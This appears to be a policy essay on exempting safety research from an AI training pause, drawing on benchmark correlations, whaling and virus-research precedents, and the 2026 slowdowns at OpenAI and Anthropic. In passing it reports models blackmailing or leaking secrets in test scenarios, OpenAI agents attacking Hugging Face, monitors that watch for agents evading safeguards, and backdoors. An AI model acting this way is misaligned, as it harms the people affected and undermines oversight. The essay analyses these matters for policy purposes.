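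The name of a research area turned out to be a poor guide to how its benchmarks behave. Calibration, for example, is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and another, the root mean square calibration error, only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p × (1 − p)

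In this formula, p is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always claims 90 percent confidence scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. One that is right 60 percent of the time and always claims 60 percent confidence scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even though both are perfectly calibrated. A class authorization for "training that improves calibration" would therefore admit ordinary capability research if the regulator used the Brier score across different models, but would largely exclude it if the regulator used the other measure.

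### Objections to the correlations, and later evidence

When adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) presented the results online in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, one objection from readers was that correlation ignores how much the scores differ. If every model scores between 70 and 71 on a benchmark, their order may match capability perfectly, but nobody can advertise a larger model as a breakthrough on it. adamk agreed that the variation matters and that the paper could have said so explicitly.

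Another reader objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores rise together even if neither causes the other. If developers started to remove dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone could also lower a correlation on purpose by choosing models with heavy safety training. adamk accepted that the correlations depend on the choice of models and do not show a causal link, but defended them as a practical first step toward identifying which safety problems will persist as models grow.

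The bigger difficulty for a regulator is that Ren and colleagues compare different models, whereas a permit concerns what one method does to one model. A method could make a model more truthful without making it smarter, even though smarter models usually score higher on TruthfulQA. The obvious remedy is to test the same model before and after training. Ren and colleagues distrust this as a research norm, because researchers have dropped similar norms once a benchmark became popular. Unlike an academic norm, though, a permit condition would have enforcement behind it.

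The correlations are the best-known evidence on the overlap between safety and capability, but they also leave out interpretability and much of the work on model organisms, the two kinds of research that most often need training of their own. Ren and colleagues did not study transparency, anomaly detection or trojans, which are backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*, because these areas had no well-established benchmarks.

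Later work suggests caution about the numbers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents and measured capability with two tests of factual knowledge. More capable models did better at an ordinary customer-service task (a correlation of 0.60) but behaved worse in fictional scenarios that gave them the chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44 across 21 models). When the researchers enlarged the set to 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, but the data were too noisy to establish whether the relationship had really changed.

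Small samples can mislead in this kind of work. Among the first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the safety benchmarks, which suggested a trade-off, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the same 18, a quarter of the sets showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, so their very high and very low correlations are probably reliable, but a regulator should not base a rule on the difference between 0.3 and 0.5.

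Wang and colleagues also found faults in individual tests. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a recorded series of actions was unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 on its main measure, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so a developer could pass such a test by making a model less capable. The model with the best AgentHarm score ranked second-lowest of 18 models on a hard science test, so it may have seemed safe partly because it was incompetent.

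One of their findings does favor separability. Models with similar capability scores differed considerably in safety depending on which company made them, and within individual companies the correlations between capability and safety averaged close to zero. The groups are small and the comparison doesn't establish causation, but the result fits the view that developers can choose to make a model safer without waiting for it to become more capable.

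### When interpretability helps people build better models

Interpretability findings can guide the design of new models, even though the field's aim of understanding makes it look like the safest candidate for an exemption. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Later that year, a group based at Stanford University used the idea to find out why state space models, an alternative to transformers that needs less computation, were worse at language. The models struggled with an artificial task that an induction head would solve, so the group designed a layer called H3 that could recall and compare earlier tokens. A model with 125 million parameters that combined H3 with two ordinary attention layers predicted text better than a transformer of the same size.

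The interpretability finding did not supply the design, and the group might have found the weakness in some other way. Still, almost any rule for safety research would have allowed the original study, because its purpose was to understand networks, its methods were analytical, and it produced no better model. Only a rule that defined safety research by its effect on the field could have flagged the study, and in early 2022 nobody could have known that there was any reason for concern.

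The audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which led Anthropic's researchers to badly translated training data, is a more recent and more direct case. Repairing such data makes a model easier to control and also a better product, and nobody has published a figure for how the benefit divides between the two. In the Jacobian lens study, Gurnee and colleagues moved from interpreting a model's internals to training it and reported a gain in honesty, which is much closer to a pure safety result.

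Even small experiments like these could have large effects. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of them had required no more than about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the MIRI draft's monitored threshold. But practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Someone who took an idea from a small safety study would often have to test it at scale before it was of much use, and a pause would make that test illegal or at least visible.

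### The argument that safety and capability are inseparable

Some writers conclude that any exemption for safety research would be an exemption for capability research too. Their argument is easier to assess as a list of premises:

1. A safe AI system does what people intend, tells them the truth and lets them see how it works.
2. Developers want the same properties, because these make a system more useful or easier to improve.
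3. Progress on safety therefore generally advances capability, and nobody can reliably predict the exceptions.
4. A rule can permit safety research without permitting capability research only if officials can tell them apart before the work begins.
5. So no such rule can work.

The first three premises have some support. *Alignment and capabilities* observes that people who build a chess program intend it to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned with their intentions. It also gives the real example of debate between AI systems, which a team at OpenAI proposed as a safety technique in 2018 and which also made image classification more accurate. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten the time until advanced AI. It argues that interpretability tools help developers work faster by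 showing them what they are building, and that people can ask a truthful AI system how to build a dangerous one. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* similarly argues that the obstacles to automated alignment research are also obstacles to capability.

The chess example proves little if "aligned" means doing everything a programmer wants, because capability is then part of alignment by definition and no experiment could separate them. If "aligned" means something narrower, such as not deceiving the programmer, a strong program could still lie and a weak one could be honest. More capable models also did worse on tests of sycophancy and jailbreaks, which is evidence against a general law that safety and capability nearly always improve together.

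The premise about prediction is harder to dismiss. Scher, who wants research restrictions to succeed, also thinks the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict, and the H3 case is an example. But the effects of ideas are harder to predict than those of trained models. An official cannot foresee how someone will use a discovery about induction heads, but can be fairly sure that an autoencoder for a two-year-old model will not itself become a dangerous system.

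A class authorization could work even if safety training cannot be told apart from capability training across the whole field. It needs only a few kinds of work that fall clearly on the safety side, and it can leave everything else to individual review or prohibition. Three such kinds are exact repeats of published training runs, repeats that remove dangerous knowledge and change nothing else, and auxiliary networks that only read the activations of an existing model. Officials can recognize all three from the code, the data and a published original.

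The drawback of this reply is that an authorization covering only the clearest cases would add little except for large repeats and suites, because the MIRI draft's FLOP limits already allow autoencoders and most fine-tuned model organisms. New methods for training honest agents, which might reduce the danger most, are mixed cases and would still need review. Even a permitted repeat can produce an idea that helps capability researchers. To prevent that, a regulator would have to restrict publication as well as training, and Scher does propose that authorities review the results of sensitive research before publication.

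Which kinds of safety training can be told apart from capability training may also change over time. adamk and colleagues report that TruthfulQA scores track capability more closely now than they did among weaker models, and they expect the same to happen with sycophancy. A list of the kinds of safety work that can be separated from capability work would need regular revision, probably by people who rerun the comparisons on current models.

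### The ratio nobody has measured

The decisive quantity would be how much safety a given kind of training yields for each unit of capability that comes with it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* called for improvements in this balance in 2022 and wrote of a "safety-capabilities ratio". As a formula, it would be

ratio = gain in safety / gain in capability

Safety gains and capability gains have no common unit, and the ratio between them is unreliable for the best safety research, which adds little or no capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method cuts a model's rate of deception by 20 percentage points and raises its score on a general test from 60.0 to 60.5. The ratio is 40. If the true gain on the general test is 0.1 and the rest is noise, the ratio is 200. If the score falls slightly, the ratio is negative, even though the method is more attractive. A regulator would do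 better to assess the two gains separately and set a limit on the capability gain.

Without measurements, theorists have to assume how much spills over. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models a fund that pays for safety research from fees on cooperation between AI companies. A share ρ of each payment speeds up capability instead, and the remaining 1 − ρ improves safety. If too much leaks, a larger fund does not help. A simplified version of the idea shows why. If a unit of research is worth a when it improves safety and does harm k when it improves capability, the work is worthwhile only when

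(1 − ρ) × a > ρ × k, or ρ < a / (a + k)

If capability gains did three times as much harm as equal safety gains did good, safety research would do no net harm as long as at most 25 percent of the effort ended up as capability. Kapelko takes this share, ρ, from the correlations of Ren and colleagues, but those correlations do not measure it. A correlation of 0.81 between TruthfulQA and capability does not mean that 81 percent of the effort spent on truthfulness ends up as capability.

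During a pause, safety research could account for a much larger share of capability progress. In an estimate Scher calls speculative, criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If safety research had contributed 2 units of capability progress for every 100 from capability research, and continued unchanged under an exemption, its share of all capability progress would rise from about 2 percent to between 17 and 67 percent. Total progress would still be far smaller than before the pause. Companies would find it hard to use the advances from safety research, since inspectors would look for new methods on monitored chips, but covert projects could use them, as could anyone who trained models after the pause.

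Some standard advice for safety researchers would also stop working in a pause. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* tells them not to advance capability themselves, because the rest of the field will do it, and adamk and colleagues would leave any safety property that improves with scale to capability researchers. With nobody scaling models up, researchers who wanted more truthful models would have to train for truthfulness directly and accept some of the spillover into capability that this advice was meant to avoid.

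Part of the ratio would be easy to measure. A regulator could require every authorized group to test its starting and finished models on the same safety and capability benchmarks and report both differences. After a few hundred runs, the regulator would have direct measurements for each kind of training instead of correlations between unrelated models. These measurements would not include the effects of ideas spreading, which took most of a year in the case of H3 and could take far longer in others.

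## How research exemptions have worked in practice: whaling, virus research and the AI slowdowns of 2026

Nobody has measured how much safety research adds to AI capabilities, but governments have exempted research from bans before without knowing how much harm the exemptions would do. The international ban on commercial whaling had an exception for science, which Japan used for three decades. The United States stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014 and then let some of them resume. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own training while protecting parts of their safety research. How well these exemptions worked depended heavily on who decided what counted as research and on what, if anything, was checked.

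### Whaling for science

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling created a commission that limits catches. Article VIII allows each member state to let its nationals "kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research" (quoted in InforMEA, 2014). The state chooses the number of whales and the conditions. It has to show proposed permits to the commission's scientific committee, which can criticize but not refuse them. The article also requires the permit holder to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so selling the meat breaks no rule.

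In 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Japan objected, which would have freed it from the moratorium, but later withdrew the objection. Its commercial fleet left the Antarctic in 1987, and Japanese ships returned the next season with scientific permits. The permits went to the Institute of Cetacean Research, founded in 1987, which used money from the whale meat to help pay for the research. The first program was the Japanese Whale Research Program under Special Permit in the Antarctic (JARPA), and two more followed.

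| Program | Antarctic seasons | Planned catch per season |
|---|---|---|
| JARPA | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 300 minke whales, later 400 |
| JARPA II | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales |
| NEWREP-A | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 minke whales |

The timing alone suggests that Japan relabeled commercial whaling as research, and one official came close to admitting it. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told parliament that the country needed the research program for a stable supply of minke whale meat, which people prize as sashimi.

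Yet scientists on the ships also did real research. They determined the whales' ages from plugs of earwax, measured their blubber and examined their stomachs. An inspector checking for research on board would have found it.

### The court's test

Australia sued Japan in May 2010 in the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, and New Zealand joined the case in support. *Australia v. Japan*, a summary from the American Society of International Law, describes how the three countries disagreed. Japan argued that whaling under Article VIII lay wholly outside the convention and that the court had no power to judge the permits. New Zealand called the article a limited exception. Australia accepted that killing whales for science is sometimes necessary and can be lawful, but denied that JARPA II qualified.

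In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Australia asked the International Court of Justice to define scientific research by four criteria. A program would have to have defined and achievable objectives, use appropriate methods (killing whales only if nothing else would work), submit to peer review, and avoid harming whale stocks. The court did not adopt these criteria and saw no need to devise others or give a general definition.

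Instead, the judges asked two narrower questions: whether the program involved scientific research at all, and whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. To answer the second, they examined whether the program's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives", as quoted in the Environmental Law Alliance Worldwide's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*.

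Motive matters very little in this test. The judges accepted that officials might also want to protect jobs or supply meat, and said that neither this nor selling the meat to fund the program would disqualify it. But the research aims alone had to justify the scale of the killing. The court thereby avoided the main weakness of defining research by its purpose, which is that outsiders cannot verify that purpose.

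On the first question, the judges of the International Court of Justice thought JARPA II's activities could broadly be called scientific research. The program failed on the second, and the court ruled by twelve votes to four that Article VIII did not cover its permits. Whaling under those permits therefore broke three rules of the convention's schedule, including the moratorium.

The judges first looked at whether Japan had needed to kill so many whales. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling*, Australia and others had shown that scientists could get much of the information from satellite tags, small tissue samples, photographs of individual whales and recordings of their calls. The judges accepted that some data, such as stomach contents, was hard to get from living whales. But they found no evidence that Japan had seriously studied whether other methods could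 reduce the catch.

They then asked where the figure of 850 minke whales came from. For a simple average, the number of animals a study needs is roughly proportional to

n ∝ σ² / δ²

Here σ is the natural variation between animals and δ is the smallest change the researchers want to detect. Halving δ requires four times as many whales. A research team can justify almost any catch by choosing δ, so an outsider has to examine the reasons for that choice. Japan's plan listed wide ranges of possible sample sizes for several measurements and rarely explained the assumptions behind the final figure of about 850.

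Other choices were also hard to explain. Japan planned to detect changes in minke whales within six years but allowed twelve for fin and humpback whales. A shorter period requires a larger annual catch, and results on different schedules are of limited use in a program meant to compare species. Japan had also doubled the minke catch before the commission's scientists finished reviewing the first program, even though the two programs studied much the same things.

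The most damaging evidence was the number of whales Japan actually caught. It averaged about 450 minke whales per season against a target of 850, and caught only 103 in 2012/13. It caught 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons and no humpbacks, although it had justified the larger program partly by the need to study how the species compete. A fire and protest ships explain some of the shortfall. But Japan did not change its objectives, and it argued in court that the smaller catches still produced useful results, which, if true, means the research did not need 850 minke whales per season.

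By then, the program had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from a total of nine whales and did not address the program's stated objectives. The program also had no end date and little contact with other research institutions.

An outsider could check nearly all of this by comparing Japan's plans with its records. The judges did not need to read internal messages or decide whether Japanese scientists were sincere. But four judges dissented, including Hisashi Owada, a Japanese judge and former president of the court. He objected that the convention contains no test of objective reasonableness and that scientists should judge the merits of a research program. Regulators could face the same objection if they rejected an AI experiment because it seemed too large.

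### What Japan did after losing

The court ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits and grant no more under JARPA II. It did not ban scientific whaling, but according to ELAW, the court expected Japan to consider the judgment's reasoning when deciding on future permits. In the 2014/15 season, Japanese ships went to the Antarctic only to observe whales.

Japan then proposed NEWREP-A, a twelve-year program that would kill 333 minke whales a year. An expert panel convened by the whaling commission concluded that the proposal had not shown a need to kill the whales. Japan began the hunt anyway in December 2015. Two months earlier, it had stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about the living resources of the sea, so that Australia could not easily sue again.

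In December 2018, Japan announced that it would leave the commission. Its withdrawal took effect on June 30, 2019, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it could no longer hunt under Article VIII.

The judgment reduced Japan's planned catch of minke whales by 61 percent and ended its plans to hunt fin and humpback whales in the Antarctic. But the government that wanted the hunt still issued the permits. It designed a new program that answered some of the court's objections, and after considering the experts' advice, it approved the program.

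Iceland used the exception differently. It began a research program in 2003, caught 200 minke whales over about four years, and stopped at that number. Its motives were hardly purer than Japan's, since it also wanted to resume commercial whaling and did so in 2006, but its program was easier to defend because it had a fixed total catch and an end.

### The American pause on virus experiments

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism to give it a new ability or strengthen an existing one. Virologists do this to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, or to test vaccines and drugs, but the altered virus could escape. Two teams caused alarm in 2011 by making H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets. In 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents with dangerous microbes, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax.

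On October 17, 2014, the White House announced a pause on new federal funding for experiments that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals via the respiratory route. Researchers could still test naturally occurring viruses unless they had reason to expect the tests to enhance them. The government asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop the covered experiments voluntarily.

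The criterion was based on an experiment's expected result, regardless of the scientist's purpose or method. In practice, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, decided which of its projects met the criterion. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects. The NIH had since let ten of them resume under exceptions, five on influenza and five on MERS.

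The MERS projects show how a criterion based on results can catch work that few people consider dangerous. The MERS virus does not make ordinary mice sick, so researchers who want to test a vaccine on mice either alter the mice or adapt the virus to them. An adapted virus met the criterion because it is more harmful in a mammal, though it may be no more dangerous to people, or even less so. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, was among those who had to stop such work. The NIH let several of these projects resume within about two months.

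Many virologists complained that the wording was far too broad. They said it could also obstruct routine studies of influenza vaccines and drug resistance, and that scientists could not always predict whether an experiment would make a virus more harmful. Because of this uncertainty, a cautious official could expect almost any experiment to enhance a virus, and an honest researcher could fail to foresee that one would.

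Critics of gain-of-function research, by contrast, thought the pause was too weak. It covered only federal funding, so it could not stop work that someone else paid for, and the agency that granted exceptions had also chosen to fund the projects. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that the most dangerous experiments had produced modest knowledge and done almost nothing to prepare for a pandemic, while risking an accidental one. On this view, even a well-administered exception might be a mistake.

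The government used the three years to commission a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages and to narrow the criterion. In December 2017, it replaced the pause with a special review for proposals expected to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". Such a pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely among people and to make them seriously ill, and the rule excluded ordinary vaccine development and surveillance. The reviewers kept their deliberations secret, and over the next five years the department that ran the process sent them only a handful of projects. Critics now worried about the projects that the department didn't send for review.

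### The project that negotiated its own limit

One dispute from the pause is especially relevant to AI. EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The researchers combined the backbone of one bat virus with the spike proteins of others. Spike proteins help determine which cells a virus can enter. In May 2016, NIH staff asked whether this work fell under the pause.

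EcoHealth argued that it did not, partly because nobody had shown that the original virus infected people. The NIH agreed in July, on the condition that the researchers stop and notify the agency if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Correspondence released later shows that EcoHealth had proposed this limit itself.

In later experiments, mice with a human receptor became sicker when infected with one of the combined viruses than with the original. In October 2021, the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had described the results in a 2018 report, and disputed that its measurements showed the kind of growth the condition covered. The final report on the grant period had reached the NIH nearly two years late. In January 2023, the health department's inspector general found that the NIH had not monitored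 the grant effectively. The NIH has said that these viruses were too genetically distant from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

EcoHealth described the experiments to the NIH before doing them, so this was not simply relabeling. The dispute was over whether the restriction applied, so the group never needed an exception. The numerical limit was less objective than it looked, because the parties had not settled which measurement counted and the NIH relied on the researchers to report when they had crossed it. A regulator who allowed AI training up to a certain gain in capability would face the same two problems.

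### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

The AI companies' slowdowns had no legal force. Each company chose what to stop and what to continue, and could change its mind.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company meanwhile continued smaller training runs and evaluations to assess how its models behaved, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding.

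This is close to the exemption that a binding pause might contain, with OpenAI as both researcher and regulator. OpenAI chose the size of the smaller runs and decided what they had to show. The runs also had a commercial purpose, because good results would let the larger run go ahead. That doesn't make them less useful for safety, but a company that loses money every week it waits has a reason to accept weak evidence.

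OpenAI handled a second restriction differently. It had stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters if they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later built a more limited way to run code and assessed each workload before allowing it to resume. Many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work.

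Safety work thus got priority but no exemption from the security requirements. Under such a rule, a team gains less by presenting capability research as safety research than it would under an exemption. It might resume a few weeks earlier, but its work would still have to meet the same security standard. The drawback is that urgent safety research also stops until its environment meets that standard.

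OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. Classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators examine suspicious cases for theft, unauthorized access and attempts to evade safeguards. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. It could stop a dangerous agent, but it does not check whether research is labeled correctly, so a company could run capability research without setting off an alert.

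OpenAI went further in September, when it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models to carry out safety and security work, according to a statement it published on November 30. The company says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Evaluation is an important part of safety research, so OpenAI was evidently prepared to interrupt some safety work when it considered the models too risky to run. It also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

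That uncertainty weakens a voluntary rule. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. She also reports that Astra's outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Smaller runs may have produced useful evidence during the pause, but OpenAI did not have to wait until outsiders judged it sufficient.

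### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's slowdown had two parts, and only the first concerned training. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company was moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January while smaller research continued. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the delay to shift staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company will wait longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January.

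Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay applied to one large training run and restricted very little else, so safety research could continue without anyone having to decide whether a small experiment counted as safety or capability work.

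Outsiders could not check the delay, however. The blog Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. But Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

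The second part is a 14-day wait after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it can use it for alignment, security and other safety work. It can also continue to train any model, with help from older models or from people. The wait is meant to keep each new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor.

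Suppose a researcher at Anthropic gets access to a new model three days after its training ends. She is allowed to ask it to write code for detecting hidden goals, but she has to use an older model if she wants help designing a faster training algorithm. From the fifteenth day, she can use the new model for both.

Now suppose she wants the new model to build programming tests that other models cannot pass by cheating. Such tests make a model easier to control and also more useful, so the task might or might not count as safety work. If Anthropic decides that it does, the new model can start at once.

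Anthropic released major models on September 22 and November 9, 48 days apart. If it finished training them at similar intervals, a 14-day wait would take up more than a quarter of the time between models. A team could therefore gain a meaningful head start by mislabeling a task, though much less than it could under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for American law.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work. Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could judge this for a given task. But according to Tech Trenches, he does not say that anyone checks compliance with the 14-day rule, or keeps or publishes a log of which jobs used the new model. The blog compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which its author has seen an agent ignore even when they were in capital letters.

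METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published findings on how quickly the company's models were improving. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. An evaluator would need broad access to judge whether a task qualifies for the exemption, because the task's label may look reasonable even if the team's use of the result is not.

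Amodei agrees that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, and offers the 14-day wait as an experiment. It could become a useful one if Anthropic recorded every exempted task and let METR examine a random sample. After a few models, these checks would provide evidence of how often evaluators disagreed with the company's labels. No such figures existed by December 2026.

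### When relabeling pays, and where the comparisons fail

Of these cases, only whaling provides strong evidence of relabeling. The institute could sell what its research produced, and the government that issued the permits also wanted the hunt to continue. A training run also produces something of value, the trained model. If a company could sell a model it had trained under a safety exemption, or use it to write code, it would have the same incentive as the whalers, with far more money at stake.

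The court's test can be adapted to a company that asks to train five models with 10^24 FLOP each to find out whether deception becomes harder to detect as models grow. An official who followed the court's reasoning would accept that this is research but question its scale, asking whether existing models could be used for some of the comparison, why the company needs five runs, and what size of effect they would detect. If the company trained only one model, published nothing about deception and kept using the model, its conduct would resemble Japan's.

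The official could ask about alternatives and sample sizes before the first run. But some of the strongest evidence against JARPA II, that it caught far fewer whales than planned and published little, emerged only after years of hunting. The test is therefore better suited to auditing a program than to approving it. Under a class authorization, auditors could use it to penalize a group without proving bad faith. A license could require the group to explain its sample sizes in advance, but an official would still have to check what the group actually did.

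Delay is a more serious problem. JARPA II had been running for more than eight years when the court stopped it, and the lawsuit alone took nearly four years. Whale stocks can survive a few seasons of excessive catches. But if the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate MIRI uses, it falls by a factor of 81 in four years. A court might rule that a company should not have trained its model, but by then anyone with a small cluster might be able to train one like it.

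Revoking a permit also has different effects in whaling and AI training. When Japan lost its permits, the whales still in the ocean were safe from that program. A trained model still exists after its permit is revoked, and someone can copy it in minutes.

The virus pause is the better comparison for danger, because a single experiment might cause a disaster. That risk explains why American officials accepted a criterion that stopped some harmless work, then released projects one at a time, which was feasible because there were only 21. The automated safety laboratory described earlier, at 200 training runs a day, would do 21 runs in about two and a half hours.

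Virologists also depended on government money and did not sell the viruses they altered, whereas large AI companies pay for their own training and profit from the result. A pause that only withheld funding would barely affect these companies. The EcoHealth dispute may still show how they would respond to a binding pause. Before claiming an exemption for safety research, a company would probably argue that the pause did not cover its run, for example because it was only modifying an old model or because generating text did not count as training.

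There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic relabeled capability research as safety research during their slowdowns. But outsiders have no records that would show it, and neither company had much need to do it, because a company can end its own waiting period early by changing the rule. In a binding pause, however, calling a large training run safety research might be the only legal way to carry it out.

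## Limits that do not depend on the researcher's motive

Researchers have an incentive to relabel capability research as alignment research when the label on a run decides whether it is legal. A regulator could instead set conditions that apply to every run regardless of its purpose, chosen so that a capability researcher who met them all would gain little. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits also prevent disputes over what words mean. They cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons.

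A company that relabels a run could get a better model, a better training method, or knowledge that its competitors lack. Limits on computation, the starting model and the resulting capability make the trained model less valuable. A list of approved methods keeps new training methods out of exempted runs. Confinement stops the company from using the model, and mandatory publication makes it share what it has learned.

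### A compute ceiling

A compute ceiling limits the number of operations in a run. Inspectors can check it without reading any code, because the number of chips, their top speed and the length of the run set an upper bound. An H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the standard 16-bit format, so 16 of them cannot exceed 9.6 × 10^21 operations in a week at that precision, whatever they are training. Scher and colleagues would count operations in the format the developer used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the count by using less precise arithmetic.

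Capability researchers could still test new algorithms on small models and improve models without larger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its less capable predecessor. A developer can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, and a limit on training does not count that computation. This makes each answer expensive, but the expense may not last, because Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls fast.

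A limit on each run also allows a company to train a model further by chaining runs together. Suppose it trains a model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's monitored threshold, and then starts another run of the same size from that model. After 20 such runs, the model has had 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, though no single run needed approval. An authority can prevent this by applying the limit to all the training a model and its ancestors have received since the pause began.

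The ceiling would block the same runs, mostly large pretraining experiments and long reinforcement learning, for an honest group and for one that relabels other work as safety research. An authority can therefore apply it without defining safety research, but cannot raise it for one group without raising it for the other.

### Only models that existed when the pause began

An authority could also require every run to start from a model on a fixed list. The list would include each model's hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Altering even one parameter would change the hash, so inspectors could confirm the starting point in minutes.

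This would prevent new pretraining but permit post-training, which has recently been a major source of progress. OpenAI has published measurements of how well its models predicted text after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that these measurements barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. A company that could post-train old models freely would therefore be allowed to do much of the work that made its products better.

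Reinforcement learning for the first reasoning models also took very little computation compared with pretraining. Using 1 percent of DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10^24 FLOP for it would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of what the MIRI draft allows for post-training an older model. A rule about the age of the starting model therefore also needs a low compute ceiling.

The list should contain only models that were public before the pause. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart includes an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2. If "existing" included models that nobody outside OpenAI could use, OpenAI could post-train its strongest system under a safety exemption. If the list included only public models, a company that relabeled its work as safety research would have to start from a model its competitors can download.

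Researchers who study pretraining would lose the most. The hidden-goal experiment, repeats of Pythia with new random seeds, and weight-sparse models all start from random parameters rather than a listed model. A strict list would also stop a group from continuing to train a model organism that another group had made during the pause. An authority could allow this by accepting descendants of listed models and counting all training done since the listed model.

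### A ceiling on capability, and perplexity as the measure

Limits on computation and starting models are proxies for what the finished model can do, which is what worries advocates of a pause. The most developed proposal for limiting capability directly is Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026), which argues that companies should base common limits on perplexity.

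To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model a text it has not trained on. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer records the probability p that it gave to the one that actually comes next. For a text of T tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability is set as a minimum perplexity. Pretraining reduces the logarithm of perplexity, which is usually called the loss.

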